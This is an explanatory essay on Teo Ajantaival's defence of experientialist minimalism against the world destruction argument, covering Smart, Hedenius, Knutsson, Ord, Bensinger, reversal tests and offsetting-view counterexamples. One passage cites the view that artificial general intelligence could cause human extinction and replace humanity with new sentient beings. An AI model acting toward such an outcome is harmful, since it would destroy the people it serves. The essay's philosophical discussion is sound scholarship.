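# Teo Ajantaival on peacefulness, nonviolence and experientialist minimalism

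## The essay and the objection it answers

"Peacefulness, nonviolence, and experientialist minimalism" is an essay by Teo Ajantaival, a researcher at the nonprofit Center for Reducing Suffering. It answers an objection to moral views on which only bad experiences count and no amount of happiness can make up for them. These views seem to imply that the surest way to end bad experiences would be to eliminate everyone, and philosophers have used this objection to dismiss them since the 1950s. Ajantaival accepts that, on these views, no world is better than one with nobody in it. But Ajantaival argues that rival views have worse implications, and that people who only want to reduce suffering should in practice be cooperative and almost always nonviolent.

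The essay came out in 2022 as the third part of an online series. The series grew to six essays, which are collected on the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies Series* page. In 2024 Ajantaival revised them and published them as a book, *Minimalist Axiologies*, with this essay as chapter 5. The other chapters cover wellbeing, moral theories, the value of lives, population ethics and the practical uses of good experiences. In the preface, Ajantaival (2024) describes a personal position based only on consequences, wellbeing and experience, with priority given to preventing unbearable suffering. The book defends a much wider range of views, but chapter 5 focuses on roughly the kind Ajantaival holds, which is also the kind most vulnerable to the objection.

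### Minimalist, offsetting and experientialist views

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse, not of how to act. On a minimalist axiology, outcomes get better only as bads are reduced. There are no independent goods, meaning things good in themselves apart from their effects, that could offset bads such as someone's agony. A minimalist can still care a great deal about friendship, health or a decent meal, but only because these things prevent or relieve problems.

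Ajantaival (2022) calls the rival views, on which enough independent good can outweigh any bad, "offsetting views". Classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, is the standard example.

A view is experientialist if it makes a being's wellbeing depend only on what that being experiences. If a man's friends despise him, but he never finds out and they treat him exactly as they would if they liked him, then on an experientialist view he is no worse off. Combined with minimalism, this means that wellbeing depends on how free one's experience is from trouble, and that an untroubled state is the best possible. A person repairing a bicycle is in such a state if they are so absorbed that nothing about the moment seems to need changing. An offsetting hedonist would say that pleasure could still improve this state, while an experientialist minimalist would say that nothing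 could.

These ideas have Epicurean and Buddhist roots. Epicureans held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, and on one scholarly reading, wellbeing in the Pāli Buddhist tradition is the end of *dukkha*, or dissatisfaction. The philosopher Knutsson (2017), a modern defender of these ideas, reports never having had an experience that deserved to be called positive. For him, a visit to a spa might be "pleasant", but only compared with the discomforts of an ordinary day.

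Many people will disagree with that report, and the disagreement is hard to settle by introspection. It matters because of what the view might imply. Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, a theory of this type that Ajantaival discusses in the book's first chapter, counts dreamless sleep as an optimal state, along with absorption and meditative calm. If no state is better for a person than dreamless sleep, one could easily conclude that no world is better than one in which nobody is awake.

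### The world destruction argument

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius first made the argument, against his own theory, in the 1955 book *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues"). According to Knutsson (2016), Hedenius's theory held that good and bad both count but bad counts for more, and that some evils are so terrible that he could not see how any amount of good might counterbalance them. Because his theory gave weight to good as well as bad, Hedenius was not a minimalist in Ajantaival's sense.

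The theory's account of right action made it vulnerable. Petersson (2009) explains in *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi* that Hedenius held that an act is one's duty if and only if it has better effects than anything else one could do. Moral rules, including the rule against murder, were rules of thumb, since no such rule can allow for the rare case in which refraining from murder has the worse effects. If continued life guarantees evils that nothing can counterbalance, and the ban on killing is only a rule of thumb, then killing everyone may turn out to be a duty. Petersson also reports that Hedenius thought one must reject a norm whose consequences prove inhuman, so this was a serious problem on Hedenius's own terms.

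R. N. Smart (1958) put the argument into English in a two-page note, *Negative Utilitarianism*. Karl Popper had suggested replacing the greatest happiness of the greatest number with the least avoidable suffering for all. Smart called this negative utilitarianism and asked the reader to imagine a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer something before dying a natural death, so using the weapon would reduce total suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Yet we would all call the act wicked. Unlike a negative utilitarian, a utilitarian who counts happiness can at least object that the weapon would destroy people's enjoyment.

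Smart anticipated some of the replies. Under negative utilitarianism, a painless murder benefits the victim, but one might still oppose it because the family would grieve, or because a society without a rule against murder would fall into chaos. Neither reply works if everyone dies together, since then there is "no long run to worry about". Smart used the same point against tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny, the two principles Popper had set beside the reduction of suffering. In Smart's view, these rest on the misery that intolerance and tyranny cause over time.

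The weapon in the example kills only humans, so animals would go on suffering. Later versions close this gap by having the agent kill all sentient beings.

In 2013 the philosopher Toby Ord revived the argument for friends in the effective altruism movement who found negative utilitarianism attractive. He wrote in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering of everyday life. The reasoning is the same as Smart's, though the charge sounds harsher, and Smart had already remarked that somewhat painful methods might be enough. Ord also records Popper's answer that the conclusion would indeed follow from a criterion of right action, but that he had only meant to offer a rule of thumb for public policy. This answer defends Popper, but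 it doesn't help anyone who does hold that minimising suffering is what makes an act right.

### Why the killing matters

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, calls this the most common argument against negative utilitarianism and distinguishes it from the complaint that the theory gives suffering too much weight. That complaint doesn't require a scenario in which anyone is killed. Ord imagines a utopia that is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving its inhabitants with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Nobody dies or suffers, so someone who thinks that only suffering counts has no reason to prevent the loss, and Ord finds this callous.

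Smart's example differs because the ruler also kills billions of people who have not agreed to die. A reader may recoil at the lost happiness, the killing, or both, and the example does not separate them. Knutsson thinks that much of the objection's persuasive force over the decades has come from phrases about violence and destruction, which portray the negative utilitarian as a dangerous fanatic.

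If the problem is the lost happiness, a theory that counts happiness as good avoids it. But counting happiness may not help if the problem is the killing, because under any theory on which only outcomes matter, killing everyone is justified if the outcome is good enough. Knutsson makes this objection to traditional utilitarianism.

Ajantaival writes of "cessation" rather than "destruction", meaning the instant, unfelt end of a hypothetical world, as if at the press of a button. This is a fair way to isolate the question of value, but it also removes much of what made the objection vivid. Violence therefore has to be considered separately, which Ajantaival does by splitting the objection into several questions.

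### Three questions and four assumptions

The questions run as follows:

- (A) Would an empty world, one without sentient beings, be perfect?
- (B) For any hypothetical world, would the best outcome come from pressing a button that ends it instantly?
- (C) Would it be right, in practice, to try to turn our world into an empty one, even by coercion?

Question A is about how worlds rank, B is about a choice under imaginary conditions, and C is about conduct. Critics tend to conflate them, as though a "yes" to A settled C. Ajantaival answers yes to A, yes to B for every world that contains some trouble, and no to C.

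These answers have a narrow scope because Ajantaival assumes that only wellbeing counts, that only experience affects wellbeing, that only outcomes make acts right, and that each experience is bad in itself to a fixed degree, whatever its context. Each assumption rules out a reply that some other minimalist could give.

A minimalist who does not assume that only wellbeing counts could say that violence or the violation of rights is bad in itself, and that someone ending the world would involve an enormous amount of this bad, whether or not anyone felt it.

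Minimalist views that aren't restricted to experience can be based on preferences. The philosopher Christoph Fehige, for example, holds that satisfied preferences do no good but frustrated ones do harm, even when the person never learns of the frustration. On this view, pressing the button would do harm by frustrating nearly everyone's plans at once. The answer to question A stays the same, because a world that was always empty has no frustrated preferences in it. The answer to B could still be "yes", since a world that continues will also frustrate preferences, perhaps more of them. But where life is going well, a preference-based minimalist has a direct reason not to press the button that an experientialist lacks.

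The assumption about outcomes excludes minimalists who believe in rights or duties. They could agree that an empty world is as good as any other and still deny that anyone may kill to bring it about. Popper's companion principles had a similar role until Smart argued that they were only means to reducing suffering.

Ajantaival spelled out the assumption about context after the essay was published, when someone who had commented on the drafts pointed out that it was missing. An experientialist can think that years of toil are worse if the goal is never reached. On this view, a sudden end could make the earlier suffering worse than it would otherwise have been, even though nobody felt the end itself.

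Ajantaival therefore defends the pure view, which has the fewest ways to avoid the objection. This is to the essay's credit, since a reply that appealed to rights or preferences would have left that view undefended. But the essay's concessions are also specific to the pure view. Ajantaival notes that one can be a minimalist without accepting the essay's arguments. Likewise, the essay's "yes" to the button does not represent the view of minimalists in general.

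### Whether an empty world is perfect

Within this scope the answer to question A has a short proof. Let b₁, b₂, … bₙ stand for the bad experiences in a world w, each with a positive number for how bad it is. The value of the world is minus their sum:

V(w) = −(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

No term in the brackets can be negative, so V(w) is never positive. An empty world has no experiences and therefore no terms, so its value is zero. Hence no world is better than an empty one.

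By the same reasoning, a world full of people whose lives contain no trouble at all also has no terms in the brackets, so its value is zero and it ties with the empty world for first place. Critics usually leave this out. The proof works even for minimalists who refuse to add up suffering across lives, because on any minimalist ranking nothing is better than the absence of bads. It does assume that there are no independent goods. If happiness had positive value, zero would no longer be the maximum, and a sufficiently happy world would be better than an empty one.

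Ajantaival emphasizes the tie between a world of untroubled lives and an empty world. He argues that far more people share the ideal of untroubled lives than the ideal of emptiness, so it is misleading and needlessly divisive to speak as if minimalists could aim only at an empty world. This rightly corrects a caricature, but it is less effective as a reply to the critic, who may object to the tie itself. Someone who thinks that love and joy are good in themselves will reject any view that ranks a flourishing world no higher than an empty one. The tie also holds only if the lives contain no trouble at all. One slight trouble makes the populated world worse than the empty one, and question B starts from that case.

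When the essay first appeared, a reader, Rohin Shah, posted a summary for others who might have found it confusing, saying that the answer to questions A and B is yes and that Ajantaival's point is that perhaps this should not worry anyone. Ajantaival replied that the questions were too complex for a bare yes or no. Shah disagreed, arguing that if a view ranks states of the world by how little they contain of something, the best possible score is zero and an empty universe achieves it, so the theorem is very easy to prove. He thought the complex question was whether the theorem should put anyone off the view.

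Ajantaival then granted that question A is simple, and explained that most of the essay was meant to address the worries behind the questions. Ajantaival shares those worries, and admitted to feeling uneasy about endorsing the end of a nearly perfect world, even in theory. Shah added a note to the summary saying that it applied only to the class of views in the essay. By the end, both accepted the proof and thought the open question was how much it should count against the view.

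## Whether it would be better to end an imperfect world

Ajantaival's "yes" to question B applies to every world with some trouble still to come, including some so good that the thought of ending them would horrify most people. Ajantaival first asks how much of that horror comes from two well-known biases.

### Two biases and a test for them

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for the way things already are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe evidence for it, including a study that asked two groups of California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had much more reliable power than the other. In that group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% preferred the more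 reliable one. It is unlikely that both groups just happened to have the service that suited them.

Omission bias is the tendency to find harm more acceptable when it comes from doing nothing than from acting. Ajantaival suggests that the bias partly explains status quo bias, and that it arises partly because people find it easier to blame someone who did something than someone who stood by.

The essay illustrates both with the case of Bob, who opposes giving pain relief to patients who lack it, even though the switch would cost nothing. If he also wouldn't take pain relief away from the same patients once they had it, he doesn't seem to be judging it on its merits. He may prefer the current arrangement, or not want to be the one who changes it.

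This question is a reversal test, an idea from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, the same Ord who revived the world destruction argument in 2013. They designed it for quantities that can go up or down. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a safe method, one asks them whether it would be good to lower it. If they say no, they must believe that the present level is better than any level nearby, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If they can't explain it, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Sometimes they can. For example, making everyone four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, because our buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height.

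Ajantaival adapts the test to whole worlds. Suppose someone could end a world W at time T. Leaving W alone has the same outcome as creating an exact copy of it at T where there would otherwise have been nothing, because either way W exists from T onwards instead of an empty world. Likewise, ending W has the same outcome as not creating it. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, should therefore treat the two choices alike and ask whether W would be worth creating. The philosopher David Pearce has often made essentially the same point by asking critics whether they would press an ON button that produced a copy of our world with all its suffering.

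In the thought experiment, the person choosing is also outside W and unaffected by the choice, and the people in W live isolated "Matrix-lives" that have no effect on anyone else. Real lives almost always affect others. A nurse with chronic back pain may prevent far more suffering than she endures, so our sense that her life should go on partly reflects what her patients would lose. This reason doesn't apply to ending a whole world, because nobody would be left to miss what its inhabitants did for one another.

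The adapted test is quite different from the original. Bostrom and Ord point out that their test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, and ending a world is as large as a change can be. Clarke (2016) argues that even the original is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognised. Ajantaival's version is closer to their second test, the Double Reversal Test, in which they keep the outcomes the same but change what happens by default. In their example, a poison in the water supply dulls everyone's mind, and people take a permanent enhancement to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to clear, which would leave everyone cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this, so it seems that people's objection to enhancement was not to greater intelligence itself.

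In either form, the test poses a problem only for people whose two answers conflict. In Ajantaival's version, these are people who would let a world continue but would not create it. There may be many such people in the case of our own world, since it is easy to hesitate over Pearce's ON button without wanting to press OFF. But someone who would gladly create a world and would also refuse to end it is consistent. The test can therefore remove one bad reason for keeping a world, but it can't show that ending the world would be better.

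### The near-perfect paradise

For that, Ajantaival needs the minimalist axiology itself, and the essay applies it to a deliberately difficult case. Imagine a world with any number of lives, all of them blissful and meaningful to the people living them, except that one person will have one bad moment. Say that there are a billion lives worth +100 each and that the bad moment is worth −1. On an offsetting view that simply adds these up, as classical utilitarianism does, the value of the world's future is

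(1,000,000,000 × 100) − 1 = 99,999,999,999

An empty world is worth 0, so the paradise is far better if happy lives can offset suffering. A minimalist leaves out the billion positive terms, because on this view there are no independent goods. That leaves −1 for the paradise and 0 for the empty world, so it would be better to end the paradise, or never to create it. With a trillion happy lives instead of a billion, the offsetting total would be about a thousand times larger, but the minimalist total would still be −1.

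The bad moment has to be bad for the person experiencing it. Ajantaival warns against imagining a person whose bliss dips from +100 to +99, because a minimalist would see nothing wrong with that dip. The −1 stands for something like a slight discomfort or an unmet need, just serious enough to count as a problem. The moment also has to lie in the future. Once it has passed, the rest of the paradise is untroubled, and a minimalist no longer has a reason to end that world.

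A natural reply is that the person would happily accept one bad moment for the sake of the rest of their life. Ajantaival notes that many experientialist consequentialists seem to count each moment of experience as a separate being. If they are right, the being who has the bad moment does not benefit from the bliss before and after it, so compensation within a life is as doubtful as compensation between lives. This will not persuade someone who thinks that a single person lives through all these moments.

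### Bensinger's itch

Rob Bensinger had put a version of this case to Ajantaival in 2019, three years before the essay. Ajantaival had asked on the forum LessWrong why people looking for a unified theory of value weren't converging on negative utilitarianism. Bensinger replied that the claim that only suffering matters put him off for roughly the same reason as the claim that only the taste of bananas matters. Both claims are simple, he said, but they leave out most of what he enjoys and wants. He distinguished negative utilitarianism from milder theories on which suffering counts for more than happiness. He found it incredible that happiness should count for nothing at all.

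In response, Ajantaival argued that our other values matter because of how they relate to suffering. Friendship helps people cope with it, science helps predict it, and rights protect people from those who would exploit it. Bensinger answered that one could say the same of preferences, attention, memory or surprise, which are also connected to our other values. If so, these connections do not show that suffering alone underlies what we value.

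He then described a button that would annihilate all life in the universe forever. If nobody presses it, billions of people will enjoy billions upon billions of years of happy and meaningful life without any suffering. The only drawback is that the person deciding will first feel a faint itch on the left shoulder blade for a second or two. This repeats the near-perfect paradise case, except that the chooser is the one who suffers. Hardly anyone would think that their own itch deserved any consideration here.

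Bensinger also anticipated the excuse that a negative utilitarian might refrain from pressing the button only to cooperate with people who hold other theories, or because their own theory might be wrong. He asked whether anyone could really believe that this was the reason. If it were, a slightly different result in the bargaining between theories would make pressing the button a good idea. This objection is strong because most people who consider the itch case think the empty universe would be a much worse outcome. Cooperation is a reason to respect what other people want, but it can't account for that judgment.

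### Where the intuition might come from

In the 2022 essay, Ajantaival suggests that people who recoil from the verdict may have stopped holding everything else equal. Ajantaival does not claim that minimalists have some further reason to prefer the paradise in theory.

Thinking about the end of a world may trouble us more than the one bad moment would trouble anyone in it. That would make leaving the world alone feel like the less troubling choice, even though our own feelings are not supposed to count. Pearce makes the related point that if a proposal disappoints a negative utilitarian even slightly, the theory can't recommend it, other things being equal, because disappointment is also bad under the theory. In Bensinger's version, the chooser's feelings do count because the chooser is part of the world, and the dread of pressing the button could easily be worse than an itch. But even if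 the critic stipulates that the chooser feels no dread, pressing the button seems no more acceptable.

Ajantaival also thinks that we worry about how our answers will look. People tend to remember a verdict on a thought experiment and forget the assumptions behind it, so a minimalist who endorses the empty world risks seeming hostile to life. Endorsing the paradise may feel less harmful. This is close to the excuse that Bensinger rejected, but Ajantaival uses it to explain the feeling, not to argue that the paradise is better.

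Finally, our intuitions about killing come from a world in which it causes terror, grief and further violence. These intuitions may persist even when we stipulate that the end of the world would be instant and unfelt.

These explanations are plausible for the choice to end a world. But nobody dies in the reversal test, where the choice is whether to create the near-perfect paradise, bad moment included, when there would otherwise be nothing. Many people will still say yes without hesitating, and a horror of violence can't explain that answer. Ajantaival's remaining suggestion is that our own unmet needs for security, bliss or meaning make us want such things to exist, even when nobody would miss them. That may be true of some people, but the essay gives no evidence that the intuition disappears once they set their own needs aside.

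Ajantaival admitted that this verdict makes him uneasy, and he doesn't try to dismiss the feeling. He accepts the verdict in theory but sides in practice with the more popular ideal of untroubled lives. He adds that the near-perfect paradise is as good as any world anyone could bring about, so minimalists have every practical reason to welcome it. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't change the theoretical verdict on the itch that Bensinger identified.

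### Whether letting a world continue is the same as creating it

The reversal test also assumes that continuing a world is equivalent to creating one. Anyone who thinks that killing people is worse than failing to create them will reject this, whatever the outcomes. Ajantaival excludes such views from his scope, and Bostrom and Ord were likewise assessing only consequences. That restriction is fair, but it means the test does not work against critics who believe in rights.

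Some consequentialists can reject the equivalence too. Bostrom and Ord discuss a person-affecting form of consequentialism, on which we ought to do the most good for people who already exist or who will exist whatever we choose. This gives us a reason not to end happy lives already under way, but no general reason to create happy people. Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, explains why preserving and creating lives might differ in this way. If an existing person lives on, their whole life can be better for them than a shorter one would have been. Coming into existence can't be better for anyone, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Someone who reasons this way could refuse both to create a paradise and to end one. By Ajantaival's test, this pair of answers would count as a likely bias, but it follows from a principle.

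In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a broader bias towards keeping what has value, even when one could replace it with something more valuable. Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that if Cohen is right, status quo bias is sometimes fully rational, and many preferences that look suspicious will pass the reversal test. Nebel gives the example of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. However good the second family is, Job has reason to wish he had kept the first. A paradise of a billion contented people surely merits this kind of loyalty if anything does.

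Nebel adds that strict consequentialists are unlikely to accept Cohen's principle, and that it doesn't protect injustice or harm, which in most cases matter more than preserving what is valuable. The principle therefore gives a stronger reason to preserve the near-perfect paradise than to preserve a world like ours.

In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book containing Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) reads Cohen as offering a theory of value that a consequentialist could adopt, but doubts that it works. If a thing has extra value because it exists, its replacement will also have extra value once it exists. Bader also asks what Cohen would say about bad things. If we should be biased against the bad things that exist, we might have to keep replacing one with something slightly worse until the result was utterly miserable. Bader finds it more promising to hold that existing things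 have a status we must respect, which would take the idea outside Ajantaival's scope.

An experientialist minimalist would answer more directly that living on is never good for anyone in itself. It can at best be free of trouble, so the inhabitants of the paradise would lose nothing if it ended. One reader of the essay objected that this goes well beyond the Epicurean claim that death is not bad for the person who dies, because it also implies that survival is bad for anyone with trouble ahead. On that reasoning, a passer-by could leave a child to drown in a pond and say it was in the child's interest. A defender of the essay replied that death is at most "less bad" on this view, as when someone puts down a badly injured moose, and that minimalists have many practical reasons to save the child. The defender is right about the practical reasons, but concedes that, leaving everyone else aside,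 the child would be no worse off for drowning.

The idea that each moment of experience is a separate being would also support the equivalence. On that view, nobody in the paradise survives from one moment to the next, so letting it continue means creating new beings, and no lasting people have a claim on the future. But most people believe they will still be there tomorrow. If they are right, and if a happy life is good for the person living it, ending the paradise would take something from a billion people, whereas never creating it would take nothing from anyone.

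## Whether views that count happiness as a good do better

Anyone who finds it absurd to end a near-perfect paradise over one bad moment could instead count happiness as a good, as classical utilitarians do. They would keep the paradise. But this is a reason to prefer their theory only if it doesn't have equally bad implications in other cases. Knutsson notes that the philosophers who use the world destruction argument often sympathise with traditional utilitarianism or something close to it, and he asks whether similar arguments work against those theories.

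### Killing people to replace them

Knutsson states the two theories as tests of right action. Under traditional utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no other available act leads to a greater sum of positive minus negative wellbeing. Under negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no other available act leads to a smaller sum of negative wellbeing. Whose wellbeing it is doesn't matter in either test, so people who are already alive have no special claim to go on living if others could fare better in their place.

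In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines. Suppose the future will contain 1,000,000 units of wellbeing if we live and 1,000,001 if we are replaced, after subtracting any pain the killing causes. Under traditional utilitarianism, this person would be obliged to kill everyone for that one extra unit.

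Suboptimal Paradise is the same choice in a world without suffering, so the killing would prevent none. A negative utilitarian would have no reason to prefer that these people die or that they live, because neither a painless death nor an untroubled life contains any suffering.

The argument dates back to at least 1984, when the philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote that many of his colleagues had rejected total utilitarianism partly because a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people take their place. Knutsson notes that philosophers have barely mentioned it in the academic literature since, while they still cite the parallel argument against negative utilitarianism.

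A traditional utilitarian might reply that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations. But nobody has explained how to count possible situations, and in some of them only the traditional utilitarian would kill everyone. Suppose our future holds 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while the replacements' future holds 1,000 of happiness and 900 of suffering. The traditional utilitarian would replace us because net happiness would rise from 60 to 100, while the negative utilitarian would leave us alone because suffering would rise from 40 to 900.

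Knutsson finds the traditional utilitarian's killings more objectionable than the negative utilitarian's. The killings that people most readily excuse prevent something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Killing to create extra happiness has no such excuse. This is a reasonable point about motives, but it supports the negative utilitarian less as the suffering to be prevented gets smaller, since ending billions of happy lives to prevent an itch is not much like putting down an animal in agony.

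Some utilitarians find the idea of replacement attractive. Torbjörn Tännsjö imagines wiser and happier successors, eventually including blissful robots among the stars, and asks why we wouldn't step down in their favour. He may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind. In an online discussion of Suboptimal Earth, one participant went further and imagined nearly all humans becoming utilitarians and choosing to make way for happier beings. Another thought this far less repugnant, since nobody would be forcing anything on anyone. If so, much of what is wrong with Suboptimal Earth is the coercion, which neither form of utilitarianism counts as bad in itself.

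Traditional utilitarians can also say that their bad case is the more far-fetched. One moral philosopher replied to Ajantaival that it is easier to commit mass murder than to create the happy beings who would justify it. Knutsson isn't convinced the difference is so clear. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and killing everyone with a pathogen would be extremely difficult. He cites the view that the only known technology highly likely to cause complete human extinction is artificial general intelligence, AI with at least human-level ability in many areas. Such a system might expand into space and create vast numbers of sentient beings, so the extinction it caused could well come with replacement. This makes it hard to say which theory is more likely to recommend killing everyone. But an attempt at mass murder can do terrible harm even if it fails, so this doesn't fully answer the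 philosopher's worry.

Knutsson's official conclusion is only that traditional and negative utilitarianism are on a par when it comes to arguments about killing everyone, so these arguments give no reason to prefer the traditional theory. He expects that they also give no reason to prefer prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, to negative utilitarianism. This does not show that negative utilitarianism is acceptable, since two theories can be equally bad.

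### Accepting a hell for the sake of bliss

Ajantaival argues that offsetting views have worse implications than minimalist ones, which is a stronger claim than parity. He supports his claim with three cases suggested by Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics who also commented on drafts of the essay.

The case of "Intense Bliss with Hellish Cessation" offers two futures. In future A, everyone lives forever in complete contentment, but without any of the pleasure that offsetting views count as positively good. In future B, there is a large paradise of intense bliss, and then everything ends in a hell. Say that the bliss is worth +10,000 and the hell −5,000:

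A = 0

B = 10,000 − 5,000 = +5,000

On an offsetting view that gives good and bad equal weight, B is better. A minimalist ignores the 10,000 and compares 0 with −5,000, so she considers A better. Even if the hell were a thousand times worse, B would still be better on the offsetting view if the bliss were large enough.

An offsetting theorist could deny that contentment has zero value. Most people would call a life of lasting contentment good, not neutral, and if contentment has even a little positive value, an eternity of it will eventually outweigh any finite amount of bliss. Ajantaival can answer this objection by making the contented future finite. But as he describes it, the case is a problem only for people who think that contentment without positive pleasure is worth nothing.

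"Creating Hell to Please the Blissful" avoids that difficulty. Imagine ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 999 where the maximum is 1,000. Adding a million people in hell, at −1,000 each, would somehow raise everyone else to the maximum. The blissful would gain ten billion units in total, while the added people's wellbeing would total −1 billion, so a classical utilitarian must call this an improvement. It is the hardest of the three cases to accept, because the people in hell get nothing in return and those who benefit were already almost as happy as possible.

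In the third case, humans can either expand into space or leave it to an alien civilisation. Suppose humans would produce 1,000 units of good and 100 of suffering, and the aliens 100,000 of good and 90,000 of suffering. An offsetting view that subtracts the suffering from the good favours the aliens, by 10,000 to 900. It would favour them even if humanity had to die out horribly first, as long as the aliens produced enough good to outweigh that too. A minimalist would want humans to expand, since they would produce less suffering.

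This case reverses the usual accusation, because the minimalist objects to human extinction. But the result depends on which civilisation is more peaceful. If the aliens would cause 100 units of suffering and humans 90,000, a minimalist would favour the aliens, and would accept a horrible human extinction if it involved less suffering than it prevented. So although the case shows that offsetting views can recommend a hellish extinction, it doesn't show that minimalist views never would.

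### How much good it would take

Defenders of happiness can hold that suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness, in which case it would take more than 5,000,000 units of bliss to make up for the hell in future B. In a discussion of another essay in Ajantaival's series, a critic argued that it seems plausible that some terrible lives could be worth accepting if enough wonderful lives came with them, at some very high ratio. On a minimalist view, no ratio is high enough, whether the suffering is torture or a pinprick.

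A high ratio makes the hell cases less alarming but doesn't remove them, because the cases can include any amount of bliss. Ajantaival replied that this is what worries minimalists. If enough happiness can justify any harm, the happiness of a civilisation spread across space could justify harm on an astronomical scale.

He also questioned how many people accept such trades. He cited a small online survey in which more than 40 percent of respondents said they would not accept one minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years. In a larger survey from 2017, with over 14,000 respondents, the most popular goal for a future civilisation was to minimise suffering, ahead of maximising positive experiences. These answers show that many people give suffering priority, particularly when it is extreme, but not that they think happiness has no value. Someone who refuses a minute of extreme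 suffering may still accept an itch in exchange for more happiness.

The critic also had a hell case for minimalists, in which 10,000 people have lives that are perfect except that each feels one pinprick, worth −1. A minimalist who simply adds up bads puts this world at −10,000, which is worse than a hell at −5,000. So this minimalist, too, would choose a hell over a world that almost anyone would love to live in.

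Ajantaival could point out that the hell contains less total suffering, whereas an offsetting theorist accepts more suffering in return for happiness that nobody would have missed. He could also refuse to add up suffering this way. Many minimalists believe that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture, and Ajantaival gives priority to preventing unbearable suffering. But the critic replied that if minimalists can refine how they add things up, so can their opponents, for instance by holding that no number of trivial pleasures makes up for a terrible life.

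One could also take a position between the two camps, that happiness can make up for itches and pinpricks but never for torture. This view accepts the near-perfect paradise and rejects all the hells that bliss is supposed to justify. It needs an account of where the line falls, and Ajantaival suggests drawing it between suffering that a person could consent to and suffering that nobody could. The view still faces the world destruction argument, which Hedenius first raised against a very similar theory.

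### Cases that affect every experientialist

Ajantaival's last two cases concern all consequentialists who think that only experience counts, whether or not they count happiness as a good. He adapts one from David Pearce's "pinprick argument". In this case, a world's future happiness and suffering cancel out exactly, for example at +1,000,000 and −1,000,000. One added pinprick makes the total −1, so it would be better to end the world at once than to let the pinprick happen. The world may also contain great art, deep friendships and other things we value, but none of these affect the total.

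This is less troubling than the minimalist's verdict on the near-perfect paradise. An evenly balanced world contains a million units of suffering, and it isn't obviously absurd to think such a world barely worth having. The pinprick also decides the matter only when everything else cancels out, whereas for a minimalist it is enough however good the rest of the world is.

In the other case, which Ajantaival calls "Extra-Experiential Fulfillment", people's lives are full of knowledge, accomplishments and relationships, but they feel neither pleasure nor pain. Every experientialist consequentialist must say that painlessly ending all these lives would be better than adding the slightest pain. This is closer to the paradise case, since there is no great suffering to explain why ending the world might be acceptable. But it is hard to imagine a friendship in which neither person ever feels anything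 good or bad, so our reactions to this case may not be reliable.

Ajantaival takes the case to show how much the two sides have in common. Classical utilitarians already tell people that knowledge and friendship have value only through the experiences they lead to, even though most people sincerely believe otherwise. Experientialist minimalists say much the same about happiness. Ajantaival quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, another researcher on suffering, who argues that hedonists can't dismiss minimalism just by appealing to the intuition that happiness is good in itself, because they have already overridden equally strong intuitions about friendship and knowledge.

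This is a good argument against hedonists who rely on intuition alone. They can still answer that pleasure feels good in a way that makes its value plain, while the value of an accomplishment is open to question. But that answer relies on introspection, and some people, like Knutsson, report that they have never had a positive experience. The argument also doesn't work against someone like Bensinger, who never agreed to reduce everything to one value.

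Such a person may conclude that both sides are wrong, perhaps because people have rights that no sum of happiness or suffering can override, or because knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. Ajantaival accepts that his cases could be a reason to reject all experientialist consequentialist views, or to keep the theory well apart from practice. But people who reject all these views may still think some are worse than others. One respondent in the discussion of Suboptimal Earth rejected that killing on contractarian grounds, which concern the terms that people with different aims could agree on. The respondent thought the same objection applied even more strongly to negative utilitarianism, because that view gives no intrinsic value to any life, however much the person living it values it.

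### Whether murder benefits the victim

In a comment under the essay, David Mathers made a related objection. Mathers asked whether the view implies that a painless murder is always good for the victim, which is a separate question from whether it permits murder. If so, a painful murder would also be good for the victim as long as it hurt less than the rest of their life would have. Mathers gave the example of young children whom the Nazis shot during the Holocaust, and found it repugnant to think that the killers probably did these children a favour. A minimalist could still condemn the murders, but only because of their effects on others, so the children would not count as having been wronged.

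The arithmetic supports Mathers. Suppose a child has had 30 units of trouble and has 50 still to come. If the child dies painlessly now, the whole life comes to −30, and if the child lives, it comes to −80. Joy in the remaining years can't change this, because it isn't counted. Another reader in the same discussion raised the case of the drowning child, which rests on the same calculation.

Vinding, who defended the essay in that discussion, said among other replies that modern philosophers still defend the Epicurean view of death. Ajantaival has said that experientialist minimalists generally agree with this view when considering only the person's own sake. But this doesn't answer the complaint that minimalists go further than Epicurus did.

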